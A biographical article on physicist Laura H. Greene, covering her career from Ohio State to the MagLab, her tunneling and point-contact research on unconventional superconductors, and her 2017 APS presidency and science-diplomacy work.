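# Laura H. Greene: physicist, MagLab chief scientist and presidential science adviser

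## Education, research posts and scientific honors

Laura H. Greene is an American experimental physicist who studies superconductors, especially those that the standard theory fails to explain. She has been chief scientist of the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory (MagLab), a US research facility based in Tallahassee, Florida, since 2015, and in 2017 she was president of the American Physical Society (APS), the main US membership organization for physicists. Physicists know her mostly for measuring how electrons behave at the surfaces of superconductors. People who follow AI policy know her for her work on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts that advises the US president. She joined the council in September 2021, after more than four decades in condensed-matter physics, and served until January 2025. She and the mathematician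 Terence Tao led its working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, code or scientific candidates such as molecules.

Condensed-matter physics is the study of how large numbers of atoms and electrons behave together in solids and liquids. Electrical resistance is a typical subject. In an ordinary copper wire, moving electrons scatter, which turns electrical energy into heat. A superconductor carries current with no resistance. Its electrons join into Cooper pairs, as Trowbridge explains in *Superconductor scientist Laura Greene to give public talk*, and the pairs form a collective state that does not scatter.

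Each superconductor does this only below a certain temperature, its critical temperature. The highest known was about 23 kelvin (roughly −250 °C) until 1986, when Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller of IBM found superconductivity at a higher temperature in a copper oxide. Early in 1987 other groups had copper oxides, or cuprates, that superconducted at about 90 kelvin. Liquid nitrogen is cheap and boils at 77 kelvin, so laboratories could now cool a superconductor without liquid helium. In the standard theory, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, vibrations of the crystal lattice bind the electrons into pairs. This does not explain the pairing in cuprates, and physicists call materials with such unexplained pairing unconventional superconductors. Greene has spent most of her career studying them.

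### Ohio State, Hughes Aircraft and Cornell

Greene comes from Cleveland, Ohio, and did not study physics until she was a freshman at Ohio State University, according to Physics Today's *Laura Greene* (2018). She had done badly in high-school science, which she attributes to dull courses and the time she spent performing music, and she lacked the trigonometry that the physics courses assumed. She caught up in a six-week crash course, according to the National MagLab's *Behind Laura Greene*, a profile from the period when she moved to Florida. James Garland, her major professor, remembered her as "extremely committed, hardworking".

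According to her CV, *Laura H. Greene* (National MagLab), Greene worked as an electronics laboratory assistant for two years from 1971 and then as a teaching assistant for a year, the first Ohio State undergraduate to hold that job. She received her bachelor's degree in 1974.

When Greene looked into majoring in engineering, she was warned that she would never find work. The chairman of the physics department was more encouraging, but some of the faculty were not. One of her sisters recalled that their parents thought physics impractical and would have preferred that she teach. Graduate school was isolating because there were few women, and they tended to miss out on the informal contacts that help young scientists advance. "It can be really lonely," she told the National MagLab, and she credited the women she befriended in graduate school with getting her through. But she had little to lose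 with people who had already dismissed her because she was a woman, so she felt freer to ask questions.

These recollections come from some forty years later, in a plainly celebratory article about Florida State University's new hire that first ran in the university's alumni magazine. But they are specific enough to take seriously. Greene has run workshops for women scientists in many countries with COACh, an organization that helps women advance in scientific careers, and Trowbridge traces that commitment to her years as one of the few women in her graduate program.

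After her bachelor's degree, she spent a year on the technical staff of the physics division at Hughes Aircraft in Torrance, California. She returned to Ohio State in 1975, taught and did research there, and finished a master's degree in 1978. She then earned a second master's, in experimental physics, in 1980 and a doctorate in 1984, both at Cornell University.

Greene's doctoral thesis, *Far-infrared investigations of point defect, paraelectric pair and electrostatic vibrational modes*, concerned impurities in crystals, not superconductors. Far-infrared light lies well beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, and its energy matches the slow vibrations of atoms in a solid. A foreign atom in a crystal (a point defect) vibrates at its own frequencies. By measuring which frequencies the crystal absorbs, experimenters can work out how the foreign atom sits in its surroundings and how it moves.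 One material Greene studied was potassium bromide containing a little lithium. In 1984 she and the Cornell physicist A. J. Sievers reported in *Physical Review Letters* a point defect that could take two different elastic configurations.

Her earliest papers, from around 1980, used a different kind of impurity, molecules of sulfur hexafluoride trapped in a solid host. This material absorbs weak infrared light but lets intense light through, so Greene and her colleagues could use it inside a carbon dioxide laser to produce short, strong pulses instead of a steady beam. One of the co-authors was W. E. Moerner, who shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Sievers co-wrote all eight papers on this work in her publication list, so he was almost certainly her supervisor.

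Greene's training proved useful after cuprate superconductors were discovered, when she took part in far-infrared measurements of them, one with Sievers and two with D. B. Tanner. She and Tanner had earlier studied a platinum salt, probably while she was at Ohio State.

### Bell Labs and Bellcore

Greene joined Bell Labs in Murray Hill, New Jersey, as a postdoctoral researcher in 1983, the year before Cornell awarded her doctorate. Bell Labs was the research arm of the telephone company AT&T and probably the best industrial physics laboratory in the world at the time. There she turned to superconductors. Her 1985 papers, several with John Rowell and W. L. Feldmann, deal with thin layers of niobium, a conventional superconductor, stacked against other metals.

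She had arrived as AT&T was being broken up. The company had long owned most of the US telephone system, including the long-distance network, most of the local telephone companies, an equipment manufacturer and Bell Labs. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit in 1974, and in a 1982 settlement AT&T agreed to give up the local companies. On January 1, 1984, they passed to seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept Bell Labs, so the regional companies set up a jointly owned laboratory, Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), to do research and engineering and to work out common technical standards. Many of its first employees came from Bell Labs.

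This history matters for Greene because biographies disagree about where she first worked on the cuprates, in 1987. Some say it was at AT&T. Others treat the two employers as one. Physics Today says she spent nine years at "Bell Labs (later Bellcore)", which implies that one laboratory changed its name, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Laura H. Greene* uses the same wording, with the dates 1984 to 1993.

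The evidence for Bellcore is much better. Greene's National MagLab CV lists her at Bell Labs until 1984 and as a member of the technical staff at Bellcore, in Red Bank, New Jersey, from 1985, a year before anyone knew that cuprates superconduct. The Physics History Network's *Laura H. Greene* gives the same dates but places Bellcore in Murray Hill. AAPT's *2024 Oersted Medal Winner is Laura H. Greene*, which announces a teaching prize from the American Association of Physics Teachers, lists the two employers in the same order. In January 1989 Greene and her colleagues presented a conference paper on recent studies "of the high-Tc cuprates at Bellcore", and the company gave her its Award of Excellence that year. She therefore did her 1987 cuprate work at Bellcore, after leaving AT&T.

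Her publication list has more than two dozen papers dated 1987, all co-written with the chemist Jean-Marie Tarascon. According to her National MagLab profile, she sped across Long Island that year, where the *Physical Review* had its editorial office, hoping to be the first to submit a new finding. She also presented her results to a packed ballroom at the APS meeting that physicists later nicknamed the Woodstock of physics. The Niels Bohr Library in Maryland keeps a recording of a press conference on high-temperature superconductors from March 19, 1987, and the Physics History Network lists the recording under her name.

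### Illinois and the move to Florida

Greene joined the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign as a professor of physics in 1992 and stayed for 23 years. (The American Academy gives the year as 1993, but Greene and the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Two Illinois researchers elected to National Academy of Sciences* both give 1992.) There she built the laboratory that produced most of her best-known results, using methods for determining a material's electronic structure from the current flowing into it. Her group also grew new materials, and her research, according to the University of Illinois' *Laura H. Greene*, included ways to predict which compounds might superconduct.

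In 2000 the university gave her the Swanlund chair, an endowed professorship. In 2009 she was one of ten professors appointed to its Center for Advanced Study. The University of Illinois' *Two physics faculty among new CAS professors* (2009) ranks these appointments among the highest forms of recognition on the campus. That year she also became associate director of the Center for Emergent Superconductivity, which joined Illinois with the Department of Energy's Brookhaven and Argonne national laboratories. She led the Illinois branch until 2015.

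Greene spent a good deal of her time on work for other physicists. She lists her term as editor-in-chief of *Reports on Progress in Physics*, a British journal of review articles, as 2005 to 2015. During those years, the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, rose from 3.2 to about 17. Starting in 2000, two decades before she joined PCAST, she served for about twelve years on the committee that advises the Department of Energy on basic energy sciences, the program that funds much of US research on materials.

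Florida State University hired her in 2015 as Francis Eppes Professor of Physics and as the MagLab's chief scientist. Her title there has been Marie Krafft Professor since 2020. She is also a professor at the University of Florida in Gainesville, where the MagLab has a second site, and Illinois lists her as an emerita.

### Research honors

The APS made Greene a fellow in 1993. Other physicists choose the fellows, and according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, no more than half of one percent of the society's members receive the title each year.

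Greene received the Maria Goeppert-Mayer Award a year later, ten years after her doctorate and two years into her professorship. The award is named for a physicist who shared the 1963 Nobel Prize for a theory of how the atomic nucleus is built. According to the American Physical Society, the General Electric Foundation established the award in 1985 to recognize outstanding achievement by a woman physicist early in her career. The prize includes a travel allowance for the winner to give public lectures on her work at four institutions of her choice.

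Greene received the US Department of Energy's E. O. Lawrence Award, which honors mid-career scientists and engineers, for her materials research. At the time, the department gave one award in each of six fields, and each came with a gold medal and $15,000. The citation in the DOE Office of Science's *Laura H. Greene, 1998* highlights her experiments on tunneling (the passage of electrons through a thin insulating barrier) and on proximity effects, which arise where a superconductor touches another material. It also credits her with finding the origin of the "zero-bias conductance anomaly" in high-temperature superconductors, an unexpected feature in the current near zero voltage.

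Greene dates this award to 1999 in her CV, and several biographies follow her, but the department that gives it lists her among the 1998 winners. The correct year is 1998, though the ceremony took place in January 1999, as Physics Today's *1998 Lawrence Awards Recognize Advances in Atomic Energy* (1999) reported that month. Ahmed Zewail, who received the Nobel Prize later in 1999, won the chemistry award in the same round.

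The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Greene in 1997, and the National Academy of Sciences elected her on April 25, 2006. Current members of the National Academy choose new ones for distinguished and continuing original research, and election is among the highest honors for a US scientist. The 72 members elected in 2006 brought the membership to 2,013 (University of Illinois, *Greene, Ceperley Elected To National Academy Of Science*, 2006). Two of them were Illinois physicists, Greene and David Ceperley, who simulates quantum systems on computers.

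Unlike these honors, a Guggenheim Fellowship supports future work as well as recognizing past work. Kloeppel (2009) reported in *Gollin and Greene named 2009 Guggenheim Fellows* that the foundation picked 180 artists, scholars and scientists from almost 3,000 applicants that year. Greene planned to use her fellowship to study the mechanism of high-temperature superconductivity, especially in the iron pnictides, a family of compounds of iron with arsenic or a related element. They were new at the time and gave physicists a second family of high-temperature superconductors alongside the cuprates. She wanted to probe their electronic structure with tunneling and point-contact techniques her laboratory had developed, and to learn more from the best crystal growers she could find about making new superconductors.

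## Research on superconductors

Greene's main techniques, tunneling and point-contact spectroscopy, both measure a superconductor's energy gap. A Cooper pair has less energy than two separate electrons, so breaking one takes at least 2Δ, or Δ per electron, where Δ is the gap. In a tunneling experiment, a thin insulating barrier separates an ordinary metal from a superconductor. At low voltage, electrons from the metal lack the energy to enter the superconductor as single electrons, so almost no current flows. The current climbs once the voltage supplies Δ per electron. A graph of conductance (how fast the current rises with voltage) therefore shows the gap directly.

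### The gap formula and unconventional pairing

In the standard theory, the gap at very low temperature depends only on the critical temperature Tc:

Δ = 1.764 × k × Tc

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy and equals 0.0862 millielectronvolts (meV) per kelvin. Niobium has a critical temperature of about 9.2 K, so its gap should be 1.764 × 0.0862 × 9.2, or 1.4 meV. Experiments give a slightly larger value. For a cuprate that superconducts below 92 K, the same formula gives 14 meV.

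The cuprate's real gap may differ from 14 meV, because the factor 1.764 assumes that the electrons bind weakly and that the gap is the same in every direction. Cuprates have d-wave pairing, in which the pair wave function is shaped like a four-leaf clover whose leaves are alternately positive and negative. The gap is largest along the leaves and zero on the diagonals between them. For weak binding, this shape alone raises the factor for the largest gap to about 2.14, which gives 17 meV at 92 K, and stronger binding raises it further. In lanthanum-strontium copper oxide, which superconducts at up to about 40 K, the factor 1.764 gives a gap of 6 meV, but the gap along the leaves is typically 10 to 20 meV, according to *Suppression of Spectral Gap and Flat Bands on a Cuprate Superconductor Side-Surface* (Domaine, Date and colleagues, 2026).

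Tunneling also supplied the best evidence for the standard theory. In 1965 William McMillan and John Rowell, later Greene's co-author at Bell Labs, found features in lead's tunneling curves that matched the lattice vibrations seen in neutron experiments. Nobody has found an equally convincing cause of electron pairing in the unconventional superconductors, the first of which Frank Steglich's group discovered in 1979.

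The definition of "unconventional" superconductivity has changed. It used to mean that the pairing pattern had less symmetry than the crystal, as in the cuprates. That definition does not fit the iron-based superconductors, whose pairing pattern likely has the full symmetry of the crystal. In the lecture notes *Unconventional Superconductivity*, Greene (2024) prefers to look at the electrons above the critical temperature, where those in unconventional materials often form phases that break the crystal's symmetry. She considers these phases the larger puzzle, because physicists can model the superconducting state without knowing what causes the pairing.

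### Copper oxides at Bellcore

In 1987 Jean-Marie Tarascon, Greene and three colleagues reported in *Science* that La₂₋ₓSrₓCuO₄₋ᵧ superconducts at 40 K, where x is the amount of strontium and y the amount of missing oxygen. Other laboratories reached similar temperatures at about the same time. The parent compound, lanthanum copper oxide (La₂CuO₄), is an insulator. Each lanthanum atom gives up three electrons and each strontium atom only two, so replacing some lanthanum with strontium leaves the copper-oxygen layers short of electrons. The missing electrons leave holes that can move and carry current.

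Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO, YBa₂Cu₃O₇₋ᵧ) came next. It contains copper-oxygen planes with copper-oxygen chains between them, and the chains lose oxygen easily. With almost all its oxygen in place, YBCO superconducts at about 92 K. At around O₆.₆ the critical temperature is near 60 K, and below roughly O₆.₄ it is an insulator. Greene and her colleagues were among the first to report how much the oxygen content matters. They worked with N.-P. Ong's group on the Hall effect, a sideways voltage in a magnetic field that indicates how many mobile charges a material has. A 1987 paper in her National MagLab publication list relates YBCO's superconductivity to its number of mobile charges. Oxygen matters largely because it adds holes to the planes, much as strontium does in the lanthanum compound.

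The group also studied versions of the compound in which neodymium, europium, gadolinium and other rare earths replaced yttrium. Most of these still superconduct near 90 K, even though several of the substituted atoms are magnetic and magnetic atoms usually destroy superconductivity. So yttrium acts mainly as a spacer, and the superconductivity occurs in the copper-oxygen planes.

Replacing the copper itself weakens superconductivity more. Greene and her colleagues made YBa₂Cu₃₋ₓMₓO₇₋ᵧ, with iron, cobalt, nickel or zinc as M. All four lower the critical temperature. Zinc, which is not magnetic, lowers it most, by roughly 10 K for each percent of copper replaced. Nonmagnetic impurities barely affect an ordinary superconductor, so zinc's effect was an early sign of unusual pairing. Cobalt mostly replaces copper in the chains and lowers the critical temperature less. In 1988 the group used neutrons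 to study how cobalt changes the distances between atoms, and found antiferromagnetic order (neighboring magnetic moments pointing in opposite directions) in cobalt-doped samples with less oxygen.

That year the same team worked on bismuth cuprates with the formula Bi₂Sr₂Caₙ₋₁CuₙOᵧ, where n is the number of adjacent copper-oxygen planes. The critical temperature rises from about 10 K with one plane to 85 K with two and 110 K with three. Tarascon is the first author of many of the Bellcore cuprate papers, Greene is the first author of others, and several more colleagues led the rest.

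### Andreev reflection and the peak at zero voltage

When an electron in an ordinary metal reaches a superconductor with no barrier in between and its energy is below the gap, it can enter only by pairing with a second electron from the metal to form a Cooper pair. The second electron leaves a hole in the metal, which travels back along the first electron's path. This process, called Andreev reflection, can double the conductance because two electrons cross instead of one.

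The same process can trap an electron at the edge of a cuprate. Consider a surface that cuts the copper-oxygen planes at 45 degrees to the copper-oxygen bonds, which crystallographers label (110):

1. An electron moves toward the surface through the superconductor in a direction where the pairing is positive.
2. It bounces off the surface into a direction where the pairing is negative.
3. There it undergoes Andreev reflection, and a hole travels back to the surface and bounces into the positive direction.
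4. The hole turns back into an electron by a second Andreev reflection, and the cycle starts again.

A trapped state can exist only if the wave is in step with itself after a full cycle. Each Andreev reflection at energy E shifts the wave's phase by arccos(E/Δ), and the change of sign shifts it by a further π. The shifts cancel when 2 arccos(E/Δ) = π, which means E = 0. Without the sign change, the condition gives E = Δ, the edge of the gap, so no state is trapped inside it. The zero-energy state, called an Andreev bound state, stays within a few nanometers of the surface. In a tunneling experiment, electrons can enter it at almost no voltage, so the conductance peaks near zero voltage, where an ordinary superconductor has almost no conductance.

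Chia-Ren Hu predicted this state for d-wave superconductors in 1994, but Greene, Jérôme Lesueur and others had already reported the peak in 1992, in junctions of YBCO and lead. Physicists at first attributed it to magnetic impurities in the barrier. However, a magnetic field split the peak far too much for that explanation. Fogelström, Rainer and Sauls (1997) calculated in *Tunneling into Current-Carrying Surface States of High Tc Superconductors* that the impurities would have had to respond to the field more than ten times as strongly as ordinary electron spins do.

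Under the bound-state explanation, a perfectly flat surface parallel to the bonds, labeled (100), should show no peak, because an electron that bounces off it keeps the same sign of pairing. Yet experimenters saw peaks of similar size on (100) and (110) surfaces. Fogelström and colleagues modeled a rough surface as a set of tiny facets at different angles and got similar peaks for both. Chesca later reported the same insensitivity to direction in *Observation of Andreev bound states in YBaCuO/Au/Nb ramp-type Josephson junctions* and also explained it by roughness. Roughness is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the test less strict, because a peak on a (100) surface no longer counts against the theory.

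A different kind of measurement provides better support. A magnetic field penetrates a short distance into a superconductor, and bound states at the surface should increase that distance at low temperature. *Evidence for Surface Andreev Bound states in Cuprate Superconductors* reported this increase in clean crystals of YBCO and a bismuth cuprate. In YBCO, a field of about 0.1 tesla removed the increase.

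### The dispute over time-reversal symmetry

Greene's best-known experiment examined what happens to the peak without a magnetic field. *Observation of Surface-Induced Broken Time-Reversal Symmetry in YBa2Cu3O7 Tunnel Junctions* (Covington, Aprili and colleagues, 1997) describes junctions made from YBCO films and copper. The group worked with Chad Mirkin's chemists at Northwestern University and used a self-assembled monolayer, a sheet one molecule thick, as the insulating barrier. The films' orientation let electrons tunnel into the copper-oxygen planes from the side. As a check, the group compared the YBCO features with those in its good junctions with lead, and they matched.

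Below about 7 K, the single peak split into two without an applied magnetic field. Applying a field pushed the two peaks further apart, though not in proportion to the field's strength.

This was surprising because of time-reversal symmetry, which a material has if reversing the motion of every particle in it would leave it in the same state. A loop of wire carrying a current lacks this symmetry, because the current would flow the other way. Andreev bound states also carry current, and they come in pairs that move in opposite directions along the surface. With time-reversal symmetry, both states in a pair have the same energy. An applied field produces a surface current, which raises the energy of one state and lowers that of the other (a Doppler shift), so the peak splits. If the peak splits without a field, the superconductor is probably producing its own surface current.

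Fogelström and colleagues had a mechanism for this, in a paper published alongside the experiment. The (110) surface weakens the d-wave pairing, which frees electrons for a second, normally weaker kind of pairing, most likely s-wave (with the same sign in every direction). The mixture carries a current in one of two directions within a few nanometers of the surface. Their formula for the splitting δ in a field H is

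δ = δₛ + Δ₀ (H/H₀) [1 − H/(2H*)]

where δₛ is the splitting without a field and Δ₀ the largest gap. H₀ sets how fast the splitting grows at first, and H* sets where it levels off. The formula follows the measured points well with δₛ = 1.1 meV, H₀ = 16 tesla and H* = 2.5 tesla. But the first value came from the experiment, and the theorists had seen the data before choosing the others. So the agreement shows that the explanation can work, which is less than a successful prediction would show.

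Greene argued that magnetic impurities would not explain the data, and she wanted other groups to check the result. Her own group looked for further evidence, publishing measurements of the bound state in junctions damaged with ion beams in 1998 and a paper on the state's Doppler shift in 1999. In 2001 she proposed searching for the surface magnetism with neutrons at Argonne and, in Switzerland, with muons, short-lived particles that act as tiny compasses.

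Other tunneling experiments also found the splitting, but their results differed on when it occurs. *Correlation of tunneling spectra with surface nanomorphology and doping* found it only in YBCO films with at least the optimal number of holes. *Evidence of s-Wave Subdominant Order Parameter in YBCO* (2006) reported that it began below 20 to 30 K in junctions made by breaking a crystal. That paper also favored a mixture of d-wave and s-wave pairing, but a field of only 0.04 tesla greatly reduced the splitting in its junctions, whereas a field increased it in Greene's. The two groups probably did not observe quite the same effect. By 2004 Greene's group was publishing on "splitting vs. non-splitting" of the peak in its own films.

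Searches for the magnetism itself have given the claim less support. A spontaneous current should produce a magnetic field. In *Search for broken time-reversal symmetry near the surface of YBCO films* (2011), Saadaoui, Morris and colleagues, including Greene, looked for one using radioactive nuclei implanted at controlled depths. They saw weak fields near the surface but concluded that any field from broken time-reversal symmetry was below 0.2 gauss, less than half the strength of the Earth's. *Absence of broken time reversal symmetry beneath the surface of YBCO films* (2013) reported another negative result. An earlier paper, *Appearance of spontaneous macroscopic magnetization at the superconducting transition of YBCO*, reported magnetism, but it appeared at the critical temperature, far above 7 K, so the finding does little to confirm Greene's effect.

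These null results are not quite conclusive, because the predicted current lies in a very thin layer and neighboring patches with opposite currents would largely cancel each other's fields. The peak could also split in other ways. *Spontaneous splitting of d-wave surface states* (2024) considers two possible causes, circulating currents and magnetization at the edge. Either would break time-reversal symmetry, but magnetization would not need a second kind of pairing.

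The newest evidence leaves it uncertain whether the zero-energy peak seen in tunneling comes from the predicted surface state or from defects. Tunneling cannot easily distinguish the two because it adds up electrons moving in many directions. Domaine and colleagues used photoemission, in which light knocks electrons out of a material and a detector records their energy and direction. They cut a tiny notch in a crystal of lanthanum-strontium copper oxide with an ion beam and broke it there, exposing a (110) surface with height variations of only about 1.8 ångströms (0.18 nanometers). At 6 K they saw no gap at this surface, as expected where the surface weakens d-wave pairing, but they also saw no zero-energy peak.

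Their calculations suggest that this roughness is too small to explain the missing peak, but that ordinary disorder inside the crystal could smear the peak out. The material was a different cuprate with an excess of holes, so the result does not overturn the tunneling work on YBCO. However, nobody has yet seen the surface state with a method that identifies it by direction.

Greene's group found that the zero-bias conductance peak can split without a magnetic field, and other groups have seen this too. Broken time-reversal symmetry remains a good explanation for the splitting, but no one has confirmed it. The University of Illinois therefore overstates the result when it credits Greene with "the discovery of broken time-reversal symmetry in high-temperature superconductors."

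### Heavy-fermion metals

Electrons in a heavy-fermion metal interact so strongly with magnetic atoms that they behave as if they were far heavier than normal. Since the early 2000s, Greene's group has studied one such metal, CeCoIn₅, a compound of cerium, cobalt and indium that superconducts below 2.3 K. In point-contact spectroscopy, the group presses a fine gold tip against a crystal and measures how Andreev reflection changes the conductance. Wan Kyu Park, Greene and colleagues compared different crystal directions and concluded in 2008 that CeCoIn₅ has the same d-wave pairing as the cuprates. *Direct Evidence for a Magnetic f-electron Mediated Cooper Pairing Mechanism* (2014) confirmed this with a separate method sensitive to the sign of the pairing.

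It is less clear whether electrons in CeCoIn₅ start to pair above the critical temperature. A partial gap above that temperature, called a pseudogap, would be a sign that they do. *Unconventional superconductivity in the strong-coupling limit for the heavy fermion system CeCoIn5* (Fasano, Szabó and colleagues, 2017) reports a pseudogap up to about 1.2 times the critical temperature. The review *Unconventional Superconductivity* (2017) lists Greene's point-contact work as evidence against a pseudogap, but her more recent tunneling measurements suggest there is one, with a gap that lasts to about 5 K.

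Keshav Shrestha, Greene, Park and colleagues published those measurements in 2021. They used junctions on three crystal faces, with a second electrode of lead, whose well-known superconducting gap shows whether a junction is good. A field of 0.2 tesla then stops the lead from superconducting but barely disturbs CeCoIn₅, which stays superconducting up to at least 4.95 tesla. On two of the faces, the superconducting gap shrank as the field rose, as expected, but then turned into a different splitting that grew in proportion to the field up to 18 tesla, the highest they used. This splitting persisted up to about 5 K and almost disappeared at higher temperatures.

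Greene takes this to mean that the splitting needs electron pairs, or at least pairs that have formed early. Magnetic impurities in a tunnel barrier also produce a splitting that grows in proportion to the field, and physicists once tried to explain the cuprate peak this way. Here she suspects that the splitting comes from the cerium atoms in the crystal itself, and suggests that electrons may pair partly by scattering off the atoms' magnetic moments. Her argument rests on the analogy with impurities and on her tunneling data, which lack a magnetic signal found in other unconventional superconductors. In her 2025 conference abstract, *The National MagLab and Unsolved Mysteries in Superconductors*, she calls it only "a possible new" mechanism. She gave invited talks on it in Rome and Stuttgart in the summer of 2026.

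Her other recent papers include a 2020 study of gap-like behavior in the uranium compound URu₂Si₂ and a 2021 study of how missing samarium atoms affect samarium hexaboride, an insulator with a conducting surface. *Reproducibility in Condensed Matter Physics* (2025) has two dozen authors, including Greene.

### Designing new superconductors

The cuprate and iron-based superconductors both surprised physicists. The title of Greene's 2011 *Physics World* article, "Taming Serendipity," refers to her hope of finding the next family by design instead of luck. This is difficult because no theory can reliably predict the critical temperature of a new unconventional superconductor from its formula.

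If unconventional superconductivity tends to arise from strongly interacting electrons, a method that detects such interactions could identify promising materials before anyone has made them superconduct. Point-contact spectroscopy may be such a method. In 2012 Greene's group reported that it detects unusual electron behavior in iron-based compounds above the temperature at which their crystal structure changes. Another paper by the group that year discussed the design of new superconductors together with this use of point-contact spectroscopy.

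In 2017 Greene and colleagues also tried a more direct search for new phases made of barium, ruthenium and sulfur, combining computer calculations with experiments in which they observed compounds forming. This kind of work can show which compounds exist, but predicting which of them will superconduct is much harder.

In her 2024 lecture notes, Greene still presents predictive design as a long-term question, and she no longer expects one pairing mechanism to explain every superconductor. If she is right, a design method that works for one family of superconductors may be of little use for another.

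## Leading the MagLab's science and the American Physical Society

The MagLab builds some of the strongest magnets in the world and lets outside scientists run experiments in them. Their fields break up the electron pairs in superconductors, so physicists can switch off the superconductivity without warming the material and study its normal metallic state. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US basic research, and the State of Florida pay for the lab. The strongest magnet in Tallahassee holds a steady field of 45 tesla, nearly a million times the Earth's. Pulsed magnets at the lab's site in Los Alamos, New Mexico, reach about 100 tesla for a few milliseconds.

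Researchers who want to use a magnet send in a proposal, and reviewers judge it on scientific merit. Successful applicants get free magnet time and help from the lab's staff, and are expected to publish their results.

### The chief scientist's job

The director runs the MagLab, including its staff and budget, while the chief scientist does less administration and focuses more on what the lab should study. In 2015 Greene took on two main duties, according to Florida State University's *FSU recruits leading physicist to help shape future of MagLab*. She was to help the lab's leaders develop a scientific vision for its seven user facilities and to oversee its Science Council, an internal group that looks for new research opportunities.

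Her hiring ended a search of about ten years. Robert Schrieffer, a co-author of the standard theory of superconductivity, had held the job in the lab's early years. Greg Boebinger, the director who hired Greene, had known her for almost three decades and wanted her contacts as much as her physics. He told the National MagLab that her contributions in "getting us plugged in to new spheres of influence will be immense." He also hoped more biologists, chemists and engineers would join the lab's physicists. Greene seemed suited to this because she credited some of her discoveries to looking between disciplines, where few others had looked.

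Her group's 2021 tunneling measurements, in fields of up to 18 tesla, clearly came out of her move to the MagLab. Much of her other work since 2015 has been for the wider field. She co-chaired an NSF workshop in December 2016 on mid-sized instruments for studying quantum materials, and then a National Academies study on the direction materials research should take in the following decade. She has also advised Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a high-field magnet for neutron experiments. This work gave the MagLab the visibility that Boebinger wanted, but there is less evidence that she changed the mix of scientists who use the lab.

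Greene still appears to be chief scientist in late 2026. The National MagLab's *Lab Leadership* page, last modified on May 29, 2026, lists her in that role.

### What an APS president can do

Members of the APS elect a vice president, who becomes president two years later. Greene became vice president in 2015, president in 2017 and past president in 2018. The society had 55,368 members in 109 countries during her presidency, according to its *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

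The society's president has limited power. A president has one vote on the board of directors, which had 14 voting members in early 2018, and a full-time chief executive runs the staff. The board voted in April 2017 to join an international program making particle-physics papers free to read, and the chief executive, Kate Kirby, appointed the task force on expanding the society's international work. A president can choose a theme for the year, sign letters, visit lawmakers and represent US physicists abroad.

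In an early 2017 interview with Rachel Gaal for the society's newspaper, Greene said her main job was to protect the members and listen to them. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election. Greene said she knew that some members had not voted as she did, and admitted, "I honestly don't know how to communicate with them." She thought they were probably a minority and that she therefore had a duty to protect them.

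### Science diplomacy

Greene's theme for 2017 was science diplomacy. In an address to APS leaders in February 2018, she described it as scientists improving the world through their work and their contacts with one another, "beyond the realm of any politics". The idea is that physicists from hostile countries can start by talking about physics, move on to family or music, and perhaps become friends. She once described a meeting in Oman that brought together Indians and Pakistanis, Sunnis and Shiites, Palestinians and Jews, who on paper "should not be getting along at all" but cared mainly about the science.

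The meeting in Oman is good evidence that scientists can ignore politics once they are in the same room, but politics has more influence on whether they get there. Greene's work with Cuban physicists began when the US government restored relations with Cuba. An APS policy panel asked her to report on the state of physics there, and she visited three times. In 2017 the APS brought the president of the Cuban Physical Society and 14 Cuban doctoral students to a conference in Washington. The scientists kept the relationship going when US policy became less certain.

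### The travel ban and the research budget

On January 27, 2017, a week after taking office, Trump barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States for 90 days. Greene was at an APS meeting in Washington that day. She and Kirby quickly issued a letter reaffirming the society's values and quoting a 2003 APS Council statement that physics depends on people and ideas moving freely across borders.

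The letter was mild, but restating a principle just after the government had broken it was a criticism of that government. The principle was 14 years old, so Greene could fairly say that the society would have held any president to it. By November she was more direct, warning of a brain drain in Physics World's *Charting a future for US physics* (2017). She said that young foreign researchers in the US were looking for jobs elsewhere because they feared they could not return if they left the country.

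The administration also proposed deep cuts to research funding. APS staff targeted particular members of Congress, helped their constituents publish opinion articles in local newspapers, and followed up with meetings. After an APS member published an article in Missouri, Senator Roy Blunt wrote to the newspaper denouncing the cuts. APS members contacted congressional offices 14,873 times in 2017, a record.

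Greene wrote of the society's letters and press releases, including those about the budget, that "none of this was political" because the APS considered only what was best for US science. This is hard to accept, since a budget divides public money among competing uses and the APS wanted more of it for its members. Greene also had a direct interest, since the NSF was one of the agencies facing cuts. Using the MagLab as an example, she told Physics World that losing a hundred scientific jobs could lead to the loss of thousands of others nearby.

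She was more cautious about getting involved in the March for Science in April 2017, when people in many cities demonstrated in support of research, because she did not want to take a political stance. The APS did endorse the march and hosted a sign-making party the evening before. Greene concluded afterward that some people had tried to politicize the march but had failed because it was too broad and too international.

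### The conference in Iran

The tenth conference in a series on magnetic and superconducting materials was scheduled for September 2017 in Tehran. The series began in 1999, partly to help scientists from poorer countries meet colleagues from richer ones. Greene and other US physicists had accepted invitations to speak, but in late August the US Treasury told them that sanctions on Iran prohibited them from taking part.

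Greene and Warren Pickett, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, objected in APS News (2018) to the Treasury's refusal to let them present at a conference in Iran. They had planned to present only published results, and no money would change hands. The international conference happened to be in Iran that year. The Treasury gave no legal reasoning and told them they could appeal only if they changed their applications significantly. In 2014 Pickett and two other physicists had spent two weeks in Iran, speaking at a superconductivity conference and visiting four universities, with no known objection from the Treasury. Greene and Pickett concluded that the Treasury refused them only because their universities had advised them to tell the government about the trip.

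Their complaint about inconsistency is convincing, but their legal argument is weaker because the sanctions cover services as well as payments, and even an unpaid lecture could arguably count as a service.

Greene wrote in her article with Pickett that the Treasury stopped five scientists from four universities, but in her 2018 address she put the number at seven. Five is probably the number who applied, since the article identifies them as Greene, Pickett and three colleagues. The organizers may have invited two more.

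This case most undermines the idea that science diplomacy can stay beyond politics. The trip was about as unpolitical as a visit to Iran could be, and a government still prevented it. Naturally, Greene and Pickett then publicly criticized the policy, under the headline "Hard Line on Sanctions Harms Science Diplomacy".

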